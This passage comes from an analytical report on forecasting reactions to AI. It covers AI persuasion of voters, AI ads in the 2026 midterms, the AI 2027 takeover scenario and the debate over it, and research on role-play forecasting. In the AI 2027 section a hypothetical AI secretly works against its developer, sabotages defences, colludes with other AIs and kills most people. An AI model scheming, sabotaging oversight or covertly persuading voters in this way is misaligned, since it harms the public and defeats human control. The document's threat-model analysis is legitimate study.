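| Assumption added | Votes gained |
|---|---|
| Every voter has one conversation | 2,100,000 |
| Only 5% of voters agree to have one | 105,000 |
| Only 15% of the effect lasts until election day | 15,750 |
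| The rival campaign reaches 4% of voters in the same way | 3,150 |

The 15% is roughly what remained in the British follow-up, though a campaign could avoid much of the fading by waiting until the last week before the election. The 5% and 4% are invented, but people seem reluctant to discuss politics with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude and people asked whom to vote for in about 0.01%.

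Single-persuader experiments leave out the case in the last row, where both campaigns have the same tool. The effect then depends on the difference in how many people each campaign reaches. The table assumes that opposing conversations cancel exactly, but nobody in these experiments heard an AI from each side. A voter who did might become more firmly attached to their original view, or move towards whichever AI spoke last.

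The table's assumptions favor the campaign in other ways too. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views about it, and views of a well-known candidate are harder to change. If an AI replaces a human canvasser, the campaign also gains only the difference between their effects, which was 5.9 points on the 100-point scale in the British experiments.

A rival campaign cannot cancel every effect, though. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the models could decide which positions they argue for, and both campaigns might depend on the same company. Even 3,150 votes would be enough to decide some elections.

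### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns finally used AI on a large scale in the midterm elections of November 2026. On 6 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks campaign advertising, reported $80 million of spending on almost 170 AI-generated ads (Ridout and Franz, 2026, *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*). The group had found less than $50,000 of such spending in 2024. Its next count, up to 11 October, was $137 million on 220 videos (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). The final figure was $187 million, and 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*).

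These totals are a poor measure of how much AI changed the campaign. They count the money spent promoting the ads, much of which campaigns would otherwise have spent on ordinary ads. They also include spending on videos that used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake.

More than 70% of the 220 videos had no disclosure that they used AI. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reported in June that disclosure was voluntary, although some states had their own laws.

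Rival campaigns reacted faster than lawmakers. In the Texas Senate race, the Republican Ken Paxton ran an ad in which an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and gave an invented speech about God and gender. Talarico answered with an ad in which he walked past televisions showing the attacks and said he did not need AI because the truth about Paxton was bad enough. Another of his ads was labeled "Made by humans, not AI". *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) describes this as a wider Democratic strategy of avoiding AI and using Republican ads as evidence that Republicans could not be trusted. The strategy may have been sensible, since FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* mentions growing evidence that AI ads can hurt the candidates they are supposed to help.

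Talarico won. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, calls him one of the most deepfaked candidates of the election. The title is too strong, because his win doesn't show that the ads had no effect. Republicans lost heavily across the country, and Talarico might have won by more without the ads, or by less if he had not been able to campaign against them. To measure the ads' effect, researchers would have to compare similar voters who did and did not see them.

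They would also have to find the ads. When a campaign does not disclose its use of AI, somebody has to spot it by eye or with software, so the most realistic fakes are the most likely to be missed. Private messages are even harder to track, and campaigns have reportedly begun using AI to hold text conversations with voters. An operation that changed a few thousand votes without anyone noticing would not appear in the published record. Covert persuasion by a widely used chatbot should be easier to catch, because outsiders can ask it the same questions every week and compare the answers.

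The reassuring record of 2024 also comes from weaker tools. Kapoor and Narayanan listed earlier alarms that came to nothing, including OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back GPT-2 partly for fear of misinformation, and doubted that better technology would change the outcome. They were right that demand for misinformation limits what a fake can do, but that argument concerns people who are choosing what to read. It applies less well to someone who asks a chatbot an honest question. In the British experiments, the AI made an average of 37 factual claims per conversation.

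The forecasters of 2024 also assumed that campaigns would use the technology as soon as it worked. Travis Ridout told Rogelberg that campaigns adopt new tools slowly because they worry about ethics and about how their own supporters will react. Their spending on it took two years to rise from almost nothing to $187 million. Republican strategists told Javaid after the election that there was still a lot they had not tried.

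## AI 2027 and the dispute over who reacts in time

If AI took control of the world, people would get no second chance to stop it, so a forecast of AI takeover depends heavily on whether anyone reacts in time. The best-known such forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published in April 2025 with Scott Alexander and three other co-authors.

In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research. By September 2027 it has Agent-4, a model that does AI research better than any human and is secretly working against the company. The company's safety team finds circumstantial evidence of this, but a Chinese rival is only two months behind. In one ending, OpenBrain slows down and people stay in control. In the other, it keeps racing, and in mid-2030 an AI called Consensus-1 kills almost everyone.

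AI 2027 does not hold politics constant. In its scenario, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington in late 2026. By July 2027, 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain and 25% approve, and its American competitors push for rules to slow it down. In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo, Congress issues subpoenas, and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause. The White House puts officials on a committee that oversees the company. The research has continued throughout, and the safety team has to persuade that committee to stop using Agent-4.

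The co-authors did not expect events to follow this timetable exactly. They thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI to reach this level, but their median forecasts were later. One of them, Eli Lifland, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be with that much detail. Any long chain of specific events is unlikely as a whole, so the most useful criticisms also apply to other versions of the story.

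### Buterin's objection

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, made a criticism of that kind in July 2025 in *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025). He accepted the scenario's fast progress for the sake of argument, although he expects AI to take longer. He objected that the leading AI gains "godlike economic and destructive powers" while everyone else's economies and defences stay roughly where they were. The scenario also has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and he argued that if medicine improves that fast, protection against disease should improve too.

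In the ending where OpenBrain races on, Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones to kill the survivors. Buterin listed defences already under development that would make such a clean victory much harder. Better ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light might cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold. Tests that tell people immediately that they are infected, so that they can isolate, might cut it threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system 1.5-fold. Together that is

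4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

If each person with measles would otherwise infect 15 others, an 18-fold reduction cuts that to about 0.8, and the outbreak dies out. Buterin put the combined reduction at 10- to 20-fold. At 10-fold, each case would still infect 1.5 people, so the outbreak would grow.

Multiplying the three numbers assumes that the measures work independently. People who isolate at home may still infect their families in rooms without filters, in which case the first two reductions overlap. The measures also have to reach nearly everyone, since they might cut transmission 18-fold where people use them and do nothing elsewhere.

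| Share of transmission covered | People infected by each case |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.8 |
| 99% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 7.9 |

At 90% coverage, cases would still more than double with every round of infection. Buterin agreed that many of these defences would be unrealistic to install quickly today. But he argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can put filters and sensors in buildings by then. He also thought that partial protection might be enough, because an AI already in a powerful position might not risk an attack that could fail.

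On computer security, he expects defenders to win in the end, because developers with good AI will find the flaws in a program before they release it. He conceded that an attacker who was the only one with a superintelligent flaw-finder would find plenty of them in the short term. He supported his optimism with a falling trend in flaws per thousand lines of code, but the numbers came from a survey that he had an AI model compile, which is weak evidence. He has a better argument from the scenario itself, in which 100 million superintelligent copies think at 2,400 times human speed. If they cannot write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, he wrote, superintelligence must be much less powerful than the scenario assumes. That is reasonable, provided that some of those copies are working for the defenders. (In 2026 software makers did patch at record rates with AI's help, but many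 of their customers left the patches uninstalled.)

The AI could also talk people out of defending themselves. Buterin proposed giving everyone their own AI, running on their own device, to check what other AIs tell them. This AI could help even if it were somewhat less capable than the one doing the persuading. He doubted that everyone would have one in time, but thought it might be enough if politicians, civil servants and key people in companies did.

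### Who would build the defences?

Kokotajlo reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) and answered it in the comments. He agreed that a rival company with a trustworthy superintelligence could prepare for any particular method of attack, but he did not expect such a company to exist. In his picture of 2028, the leading companies buy, join with or crush their competitors, so the only AIs able to design Buterin's defences belong to OpenBrain and its Chinese rival. These AIs are all *misaligned*, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend, and they would sabotage any defence that threatened their plans.

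Kokotajlo added that, as far as he could remember, the scenario did not say whether this happened. So Buterin had a point about the published text, which relied on competitors disappearing without describing how. It did include one step in that direction, a White House plan to give other companies' data centres to OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.

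Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how fast AI might advance, asked whether an AI could withhold defences without giving itself away. He suggested that OpenBrain's staff could ask human experts for their 50 best ideas and check whether the AI's list had missed any good ones. Kokotajlo replied that omissions rarely look like proof of bad intent. He said that OpenAI does not do most of what outside experts would suggest to prevent a concentration of power, yet the public has not concluded that the company is evil. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, objected that a whole company has far more leverage over its AI than a few non-profits have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be true if all the company's staff distrusted the AI, but said that in his scenario the leadership trusts it.

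He also thought that a trustworthy AI six months behind the leader would probably lose. By September 2027 in the scenario, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. At that rate, six months would equal about 26 years of ordinary research, although the co-authors expect progress to run into limits sooner. Davidson answered that a six-month delay seemed fine, because an AI takeover and the building of physical defences would both take years.

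In AI 2027, OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in December 2027, and the attack comes about 30 months later. Defenders who get the same ability six months after OpenBrain have 24 months to install their defences. If installation takes 18 months, they finish in time, and if it takes 36, they would have been too late even without the six-month delay. The lead therefore decides the outcome only if installation takes between 24 and 30 months. But this calculation holds the attacker's behaviour constant. An AI that saw the filters going up could attack earlier or sabotage the suppliers.

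Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI takeover for two decades, questioned whether people build defences beforehand at all, though he said he had not read Buterin's argument. He pointed out that when some chatbots encouraged delusions in their users, nobody had already built an AI to talk those users out of them, and that governments did not shut down risky virus research even after Covid-19. Two examples cannot establish how people usually behave, and the patching of 2026 counts against him. But a software company can write a patch by itself, while Buterin's filters would need the cooperation of millions of building owners. In that respect the filters are closer to the screening of DNA orders, where rules took decades to arrive.

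Buterin and Kokotajlo agree that the outcome depends partly on how far ahead the leader gets. Buterin wrote that defence is unrealistic in "worlds where one actor gets very far ahead". Kokotajlo said he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, even while AI was rapidly improving itself. Buterin is right only if somebody keeps up with the leader, stays independent of it and has an AI that can be trusted. Kokotajlo is right if any of these conditions fails, and he thinks the last probably will, because making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months.

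The leading AI companies have stayed close together so far. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. This mildly supports Buterin's side, but it describes the period before AI can do all of its own research. Having several competing AIs also would not help if all of them were misaligned. Finnveden expected them to cooperate against humanity and divide the gains, while Davidson thought one might do better by exposing the others in return for a reward.

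The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, later examined competition in a separate scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* The group kept the original timetable and explained that changing too many things at once would muddy the analysis. It therefore held other things constant, as Marshall recommended, and told readers what they were.

### How fast do institutions change?

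A wider dispute is about how quickly institutions in general can change. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month as *AI 2027*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) describes the steps between a more capable model and its effects on society. Companies have to turn the model into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change. Each step has its own speed limit, and an AI cannot remove most of these limits by improving its own design. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology.

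The AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, quotes some of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence. The two had listed about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. Most used decades-old statistical techniques. One modern tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

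The AI Futures Project answered that such examples cover only the most cautious users, while the boldest set the pace. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but in one study 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals' approval. *AI 2027* also depends on only three groups adopting AI quickly: AI companies, governments and armed forces. The US Defense Department signed $800 million of contracts with four AI companies in mid-2025, whereas the scenario included nothing similar until late 2026.

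Surveys like the one of doctors count people who ask AI one question a week the same as people who use it constantly. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project replied that hours are a poor measure of importance, because an official could get a country's tariff policy from a chatbot in one session. That is true, but it makes the claim harder to test.

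Slow adoption of AI is only partly reassuring, because the same slow institutions have to provide the protection. A hospital that needs ten years to adopt AI will not install new air filters in one year. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build *resilience*, the ability to absorb shocks and recover from them, but this requires the kind of organisational change they describe as slow. *AI 2027* has the opposite imbalance, with a government that puts AI to military use within months but barely regulates it. Each side assumes that institutions move at the speed that supports its argument. Either could be right, since buying a product is usually easier than passing a law, but neither assumption follows from a general claim about how quickly institutions adapt.

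Past predictions give some support to Narayanan and Kapoor. They point out that Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the years up to 2026 was remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society, as he later agreed. But they also predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In the British experiments, people gave more to charity when persuaded by AI than when persuaded by professional fundraisers. A small donation is a mild case of acting against one's interests, but the result is early evidence against their prediction.

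The AI Futures Project compares its critics to people who played down Covid-19 in March 2020 because the world rarely changes that quickly. The comparison is fair as a warning against ignoring a risk merely because it is uncertain. But people who extrapolated Ebola's alarming growth in 2014 predicted far more cases than occurred. A forecaster cannot tell from a growth curve alone whether a new risk will resemble Covid-19 or Ebola.

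### "People will adapt" is also a forecast

The claim that people will adapt in time is a forecast, and it needs as much support as a forecast of disaster. Anyone who makes it has to specify who will react, how, and by what date, which must come before the harm becomes too large. "Society will find ways to protect itself from new diseases" lacks these details. If the forecast were instead "The health ministry will put ultraviolet lamps in 90% of schools and hospitals by 2029", a reader could ask whether the ministry has the money and whether 2029 is soon enough.

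Buterin described the means of defense in detail and gave 2030 as the date, but he named "the world's second-strongest AI" as the actor. He did not say who would own it, or who would pay for the filters and order landlords to fit them. Kokotajlo challenged him to write his own version of the scenario in a few pages, and predicted that he would get stuck explaining who builds the defensive tools. Buterin's proposals would be more convincing if they passed this test. Davidson's argument from slow construction has a similar gap, since it shows that there may be time to react but not that anyone will.

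Narayanan and Kapoor call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". A prescription can be good advice even if nobody follows it, so it is not evidence that institutions will adapt. They decline to write detailed scenarios because, they argue, the future depends on choices people have not yet made. But when members of the AI Futures Project asked them what 2027 would look like, they answered that it would be much like 2025. That answer assumes that any large effect of AI, and any large reaction to it, will come later.

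*AI 2027* does better than its critics by this standard. It names the actor and the month for most of the reactions it describes, so readers can check them against events.

### Political reactions up to December 2026

Some reactions came earlier than in the scenario, and from people who had other roles in it. In July 2026 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,386 signatories by September. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

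In September Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed in public the same day. In *AI 2027* the head of the leading company is still arguing for almost full speed in October 2027, after the safety team has warned that the company's AI may be working against it. Kokotajlo and his co-authors let the public and Congress react but held the companies' desire to race more or less constant. Their warnings may have helped to change that desire, which would make the scenario partly self-defeating, but nobody has measured the warnings' influence.

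Parekh also writes that in June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. If so, the government had already used stronger powers over AI companies than the scenario gives it before the final crisis. It is harder to tell whether this slowed research, because a company can keep using a model internally after its customers lose access.

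The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose commitments are voluntary, followed on 29 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to his proposal that companies give independent evaluators roughly the access employees have. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. For this reaction, we know who is supposed to act, how and by when. But an auditor can find a problem without having the power to stop the work, and it is too early to know how companies will respond to an unwelcome report.

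*Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that on 3 November voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states. Opponents were worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution, which few forecasts of AI takeover had considered. The votes could still slow AI by making computing power scarcer. But companies could build in the next county instead, and then the votes would change where the data centres are more than how many there are.

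Then, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the *pretraining* of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment first. He called the delay very substantial for a race in which the leaders are so close.

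The AI Futures Project put the delay into its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, which he thinks is slightly too low. That is about 6% of the wait, which lasts at least 42 days, because Anthropic's other research continues. The delay can be a real reaction and still a small one, because six weeks is a lot to give up to a competitor who is three months behind but hardly changes the date at which AI becomes dangerous.

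The estimate comes from a model with wide uncertainty and covers only the delay to capabilities. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, the benefit will be larger than a few days' delay. Measuring that benefit would require examining the security work itself.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland, who is less dismissive, estimates that if Anthropic kept to the rule the whole time AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.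 Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and of office work by 3.5 to 5 months, on the generous assumption that the law starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

He thinks many years are necessary. His group's plan, published in July and described in Axios' *First look* (2026), would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade under a verified agreement between the United States and China. The plan specifies who would act and how, but both governments would have to accept it. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He singles out one step towards cooperation for praise, a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

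## Tests of methods for predicting what other people will do

Buterin and Kokotajlo disagreed about what companies and governments would do, and each reached an answer by thinking the situation through, as most people do when they predict other people's decisions. In a series of experiments, thinking the situation through worked little better than guessing, while groups who acted it out were right about twice as often. The result is promising, but the experiments covered only a few conflicts, and one of the two main researchers had recommended role-playing for years.

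The largest comparison began with Green (2002), *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, which used descriptions of real conflicts, usually with the names changed, and a list of possible decisions for each. Some participants read a description and picked the decision they thought most likely, as did experts in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Other participants each received a role, met the people playing the other roles, and argued until they reached a decision or ran out of time. Their decision was the forecast. J. Scott Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, suggested calling this method *simulated interaction*.

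### Will the supermarket accept?

One of the conflicts dates from 1961, when the American manufacturer Philco wanted to sell large household appliances through supermarkets. Participants knew Philco as the Ace Company. Shoppers who bought an appliance on instalments could bring in their supermarket receipts each month and have 5.5% of their grocery spending taken off that month's payment. A family that spent $130 on groceries would save $7.15, of which the supermarket would pay $3.90. The supermarket would also give up floor space, but its customers would have a reason to do all their shopping there. The supermarket could accept the plan long term, try it as a short-term promotion, or reject it.

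Two people played Ace executives. Their instructions described the plan as something that might save the company and told them to sell it. Two others played supermarket vice-presidents who had heard about Ace's troubles and whose careers would depend on the result. The pairs prepared for 20 minutes and then met at a conference table (Armstrong, 2001, *Role Playing*).

In nine of the twelve sessions, the players had the supermarket accept the long-term arrangement, as the real supermarket did. Only 15% of forecasts by students who had only read the description were correct, and 23% of those by game theorists, most of whom expected a short trial. Armstrong mentions that the partnership later went badly. The players had predicted the decision but not its consequences, and forecasting a technology's total effect requires predicting both.

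### Results for eight conflicts

Other researchers suggested that Green's conflicts might not suit game theory. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) therefore added three conflicts of the kinds that game theorists had tried to predict, and left out an earlier case in which the opposing parties never met. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

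| Conflict | Guessing | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists occupy a museum | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players demand 55% of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Supermarket and appliance maker | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover bid for a phone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| British steelmaker considers new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
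| Employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria dispute river water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses demand a pay rise | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The averages come from 354 forecasts by students, 101 by game theorists and 105 by groups of players, nearly all of whom were also students. The most common decision across the sessions on each conflict was right for seven of the eight conflicts. The game theorists' most common forecast was right for three.

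Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, managers and others how accurate they expected each method to be. The median estimates were 50% for game theorists, 40% for simulated interaction and 30% for novices' judgement.

The results say more about game theorists than about game theory. In the 2002 experiment they spent about 40 minutes on each conflict, and Green found no evidence that any of them built a formal model. (Formal models of attackers and defenders are a separate method.)

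### Why acting helped when thinking did not

Armstrong tested whether the players did better simply because their instructions made them consider each side's point of view. He gave role descriptions to 48 pairs of people, who discussed two of the conflicts from those points of view without acting them out. Their forecasts were almost identical to those of people who had never seen the roles.

In a further test, *Role thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011) asked people to predict what the parties to nine conflicts would do by imagining themselves in those parties' positions. Students were right 33% of the time and naval postgraduates, who counted as experts, 31%, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups of novices who acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time.

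Armstrong's explanation is that a conflict is a series of actions and reactions, which are hard to follow in one's head. Suppose a negotiation takes five moves and a forecaster has an 80% chance of predicting each one correctly, given the moves before it. The chance of getting all five right is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

Players don't have to predict the other side's next move, because they hear it and respond. Their own moves may still differ from the real parties', so the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that acting will work better. But it shows how someone who understands each party fairly well can still get the result wrong.

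Roles also change what people are willing to do. In 1969, medical scientists unanimously advised taking the drug Panalba off the market. When Armstrong asked 71 people what they would do as individuals, only 2% chose to keep selling it and fight the ban. Of 83 groups that played the board of Upjohn, the drug's manufacturer, 76% made that choice, as the real board had.

Green later left out the Panalba case because the regulators were absent from it. It is also the only case in which game theorists predicted better than the players, with 84% correct. A company defending its profits against an absent opponent behaves much as simple economic theory assumes, and forecasters have few exchanges to keep track of. One case does not establish a rule, but this one fits the explanation that acting helps most when the parties respond to each other.

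### Learning from similar cases

Experts can also look for past conflicts that resemble the present one, but people often stop at the first example that supports what they already think. Green and Armstrong (2004) tested a stricter procedure in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*. Each expert listed as many similar cases as possible, rated their similarity from 0 to 10, and matched each case's outcome to one of the possible decisions. The researchers then used the outcome of the highest-rated case as the forecast.

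For the takeover bid, one completed questionnaire listed a bank takeover rated 8, a merger of government agencies rated 4, and a merger of two facilities rated 3. The bank takeover implied that the bid would succeed at about the offered price, so that became the forecast. The bidder, Alltel, instead bought only the other company's mobile phone business. The merger of two facilities, the lowest-rated case, had implied that outcome.

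Across the eight conflicts, forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for experts using their own judgement. Experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time, though they made only 23 forecasts. In 22 cases, an expert's final prediction contradicted their own analogies. Those predictions were right 25% of the time, while the mechanical rule would have been right 45% of the time.

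### How strong is the evidence?

Simulated interaction forecast more accurately than the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that would be (½)⁸, or 1 in 256, so the difference is unlikely to be luck.

It is harder to say how accurate acting would be in the next conflict. The 105 sessions cover only eight conflicts, and every session on the same conflict uses the same description and has the same right answer, so the sessions are not independent tests. If the eight conflicts were a random sample, the margin of error on the 62% would be about 17 percentage points either way, but researchers chose cases that interested them and had enough published detail.

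Armstrong had promoted role playing since the 1970s, and much of the early data came from his own studies. With the journal editor's permission, he told Green that the 2002 paper would be accepted if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers' concerns. He expected the reviewers to reject the paper because its results were so surprising. He then defended it in a published commentary. This doesn't make the results wrong, but Armstrong and Green supplied much of the material and also judged its quality.

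Both men checked whether the choice of conflicts had favoured acting. Green found that acting cut the game theorists' errors by 49% in the four conflicts they found easiest and by 45% in the four they found hardest. These similar reductions suggest that acting's advantage didn't come from selecting conflicts that were unusually hard to judge, but they don't show whether all eight were unusually easy to act out.

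The lists of decisions are another weakness. They show forecasters possibilities they might otherwise have overlooked, and for six of the eight conflicts the researchers wrote the list after the conflict was over. Hindsight in the lists cannot explain the whole result, because simulated interaction scored 82% for the nurses and 60% for the football players, the two conflicts whose lists were written before the outcome. Armstrong also published his prediction of a football strike in the *Philadelphia Inquirer* in July 1982, well before the players walked out.

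For three conflicts, most of the five people Green asked thought that no option fully matched what had happened. They rated how useful each option would have been as a forecast, from 0 to 10. On this scale, forecasts from simulated interaction averaged 6.6, game theorists' forecasts 4.3 and random choice 4.1.

A smaller problem is that participants might have recognised the cases. The researchers discarded forecasts from people who correctly identified a conflict, and nobody recognised the three conflicts Green added in 2005. A participant might half remember a famous strike without being able to name it, but that would help readers as well as players.

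Green (2002), in *Embroiled in a conflict*, replied to the published criticisms and concluded that none undermined his preference for role playing. A replication in which sceptics choose the conflicts would be more convincing. Armstrong invited believers in game theory to run one.

### From two parties to thousands

Role-playing becomes less useful as the number of parties grows. Beginning in 1908, students at Washington and Lee University held mock conventions to predict whom the party out of power would nominate for president, with participants representing many states and interest groups. In the twelve contests up to 1984 that also had opinion polls, the mock convention was right eight times, as was simply picking whoever led the polls.

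In the county with the new surveying drone, a few sessions might show whether the land registry would accept one map for a whole village, because a handful of officials and surveyors would settle that. To estimate how many surveys thousands of landowners would order at half the price, it would be better to offer that price in a few villages and count the orders. Bank customers also decided individually, not in a meeting, to start using their phones. The September 2026 agreement among the heads of AI companies that progress should slow down is much closer to the decisions Green studied.

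Simulated interaction is also little help in predicting timing, because a session compresses weeks or months into an hour or so, and the lists seldom included dates. Past cases can help, as in a story Green and Armstrong retell about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was helping to design a school course in Israel. His team members predicted that their proposal would take 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the most experienced member to recall similar projects. About 40% had never finished, and none of the rest had taken less than seven years. The team took eight years. One story is weak evidence, but it is worth asking anyone who expects a new law or new air filters within two years how similar projects went.

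### Wargames and exercises about AI

Armed forces were acting out conflicts long before forecasting researchers were. Armstrong recounts how senior American officers role-played the bombing of North Vietnam and found that a limited campaign would fail. The president still chose a limited campaign, which failed. In New Zealand, executives at the power company Contact Energy acted out how rival generators would behave in a new electricity market. They ignored the result because it contradicted their beliefs, and a manager later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future".

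People like to retell stories of ignored warnings that came true, and they more easily forget exercises that predicted the wrong thing. Such stories therefore can't provide a success rate, but Green's experiments could because he counted every session.

Many wargames and *tabletop exercises*, in which players talk through an imagined crisis, are meant to train people or expose weaknesses in a plan. A single session gives a poor forecast even when the method works. In the takeover case, the right decision was the most common outcome, but only four of the ten sessions reached it. Armstrong recommends about ten sessions, half with one description of the situation and half with another, and more if the results differ widely.

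The scenario in *AI 2027* drew on exercises of this kind. Some of the decisions players make in an exercise about AI takeover can be scored against real events, although the final outcome can't be, since there has been no takeover. For example, if organisers in 2025 recorded how often the player running the leading AI company called for a slowdown, they can compare that with what Amodei did in 2026.

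Casting is also harder in these exercises. Armstrong found little sign that it matters whether students or experts play a role, but that finding compares one group of people with another. A person playing a superhuman AI cannot think as fast as the AI would and may not share its aims, so the organisers have to write the aims into the instructions. If the instructions tell the player to seek power in secret, the exercise may show how a company would respond to such an AI, but it provides no evidence that real AI systems will seek power.

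### Language models as players

Language models can now play the companies, governments and voters. Researchers can use them to easily run thousands of sessions, vary the description each time, and include far more parties than would fit around a table. The accuracy figures from Green and Armstrong's experiments do not apply to these sessions, because all the players in those experiments were people.

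The same eight conflicts would be a poor test of a language model. Green's articles name the real parties to several of them, and a model may have learned from those articles or from news reports. A researcher can ask a person whether a case looks familiar and discard the forecast if it does, but training text can influence a model's answer even if the model does not identify the case. A fair test needs conflicts that were settled after the model's training data ends, with forecasts recorded before the conflicts were settled.

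Researchers can compare language models' choices with human players' choices without waiting for a real conflict to end, so this test is quicker. But it only measures how closely the models resemble the players. A model that perfectly reproduced the decisions of Green's student players would still have been wrong in 38% of sessions.

Running more sessions does not remove an error that all the sessions share. Developers train chatbots to be helpful, so a model playing an angry union leader might settle too readily. Suppose it settles in 70% of sessions when the real union would strike. Ten sessions would give a rough estimate of that 70% and 10,000 a precise one, but the forecast would be wrong either way. Using several models would help only if they did not all have the same tendency.

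When the question is how AI agents will behave, a test can use those agents directly instead of having a language model stand in for someone else. A company that wants to know how its purchasing agent will respond to a supplier's sales agent can run the two against each other. The test needs to use the same versions, instructions and tools as in real use, and its result will be out of date once either company changes its model.

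## Conditional forecasts and models that include reactions

When a forecast involves too many people to act out their decisions, the forecaster can ask about each reaction in turn or build a model that calculates the reactions. Economists and forecasting platforms now use both methods for AI, but almost all of their forecasts are for dates that haven't arrived yet.

### Splitting one question into several

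Suppose a country has 100,000 translators, and new software halves the time a translation takes. If everything else stays constant, half the jobs disappear. But clients may order twice as many translations once the price falls. The government may also require a translator to check and sign every text, in which case a translation would take 60% of the old time instead of 50%.

A forecaster gives a 30% chance that orders double and a 70% chance that they stay the same. The government is more likely to act if translators are losing work, so the forecaster puts the chance of the rule at 20% if orders double and 50% if they don't.

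| Orders | Signature rule | Chance | Translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double | Yes | 0.30 × 0.20 = 6% | 120,000 |
| Double | No | 0.30 × 0.80 = 24% | 100,000 |
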